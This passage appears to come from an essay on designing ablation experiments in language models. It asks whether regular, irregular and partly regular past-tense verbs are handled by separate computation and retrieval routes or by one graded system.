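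In the most convincing experiment, researchers would choose components using one set of verbs, decide how to ablate them, and predict how much each ability should decline, all before testing other verbs. They could test the computation route with invented verbs. Irregular verbs can't be invented, so to test the retrieval route, researchers could select components using "sing" and "drive" and then test "throw". If the damage affected only the verbs used for selection, they would have found memories of particular words instead of a retrieval route. Yavuz's groups of units were similarly specific, affecting other two-step questions much less than rewordings of the original ones.

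The results should also hold for models of several sizes. Feucht and colleagues' four models all had between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters. A split that appears in small models but fades in larger ones could be the kind of artifact Bullinaria described. It would be much harder to attribute the split to chance if it persisted in larger models, with verbs matched for frequency and ablations for severity.

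Partly regular verbs such as "kept" would help to distinguish two routes from one graded system. If they come only from memory, as words-and-rules theory holds, removing the retrieval components should harm them about as much as it harms equally common verbs like "sang". If they share connections with regular verbs, damage that ruins "sang" should harm "kept" less, and "walked" less still.
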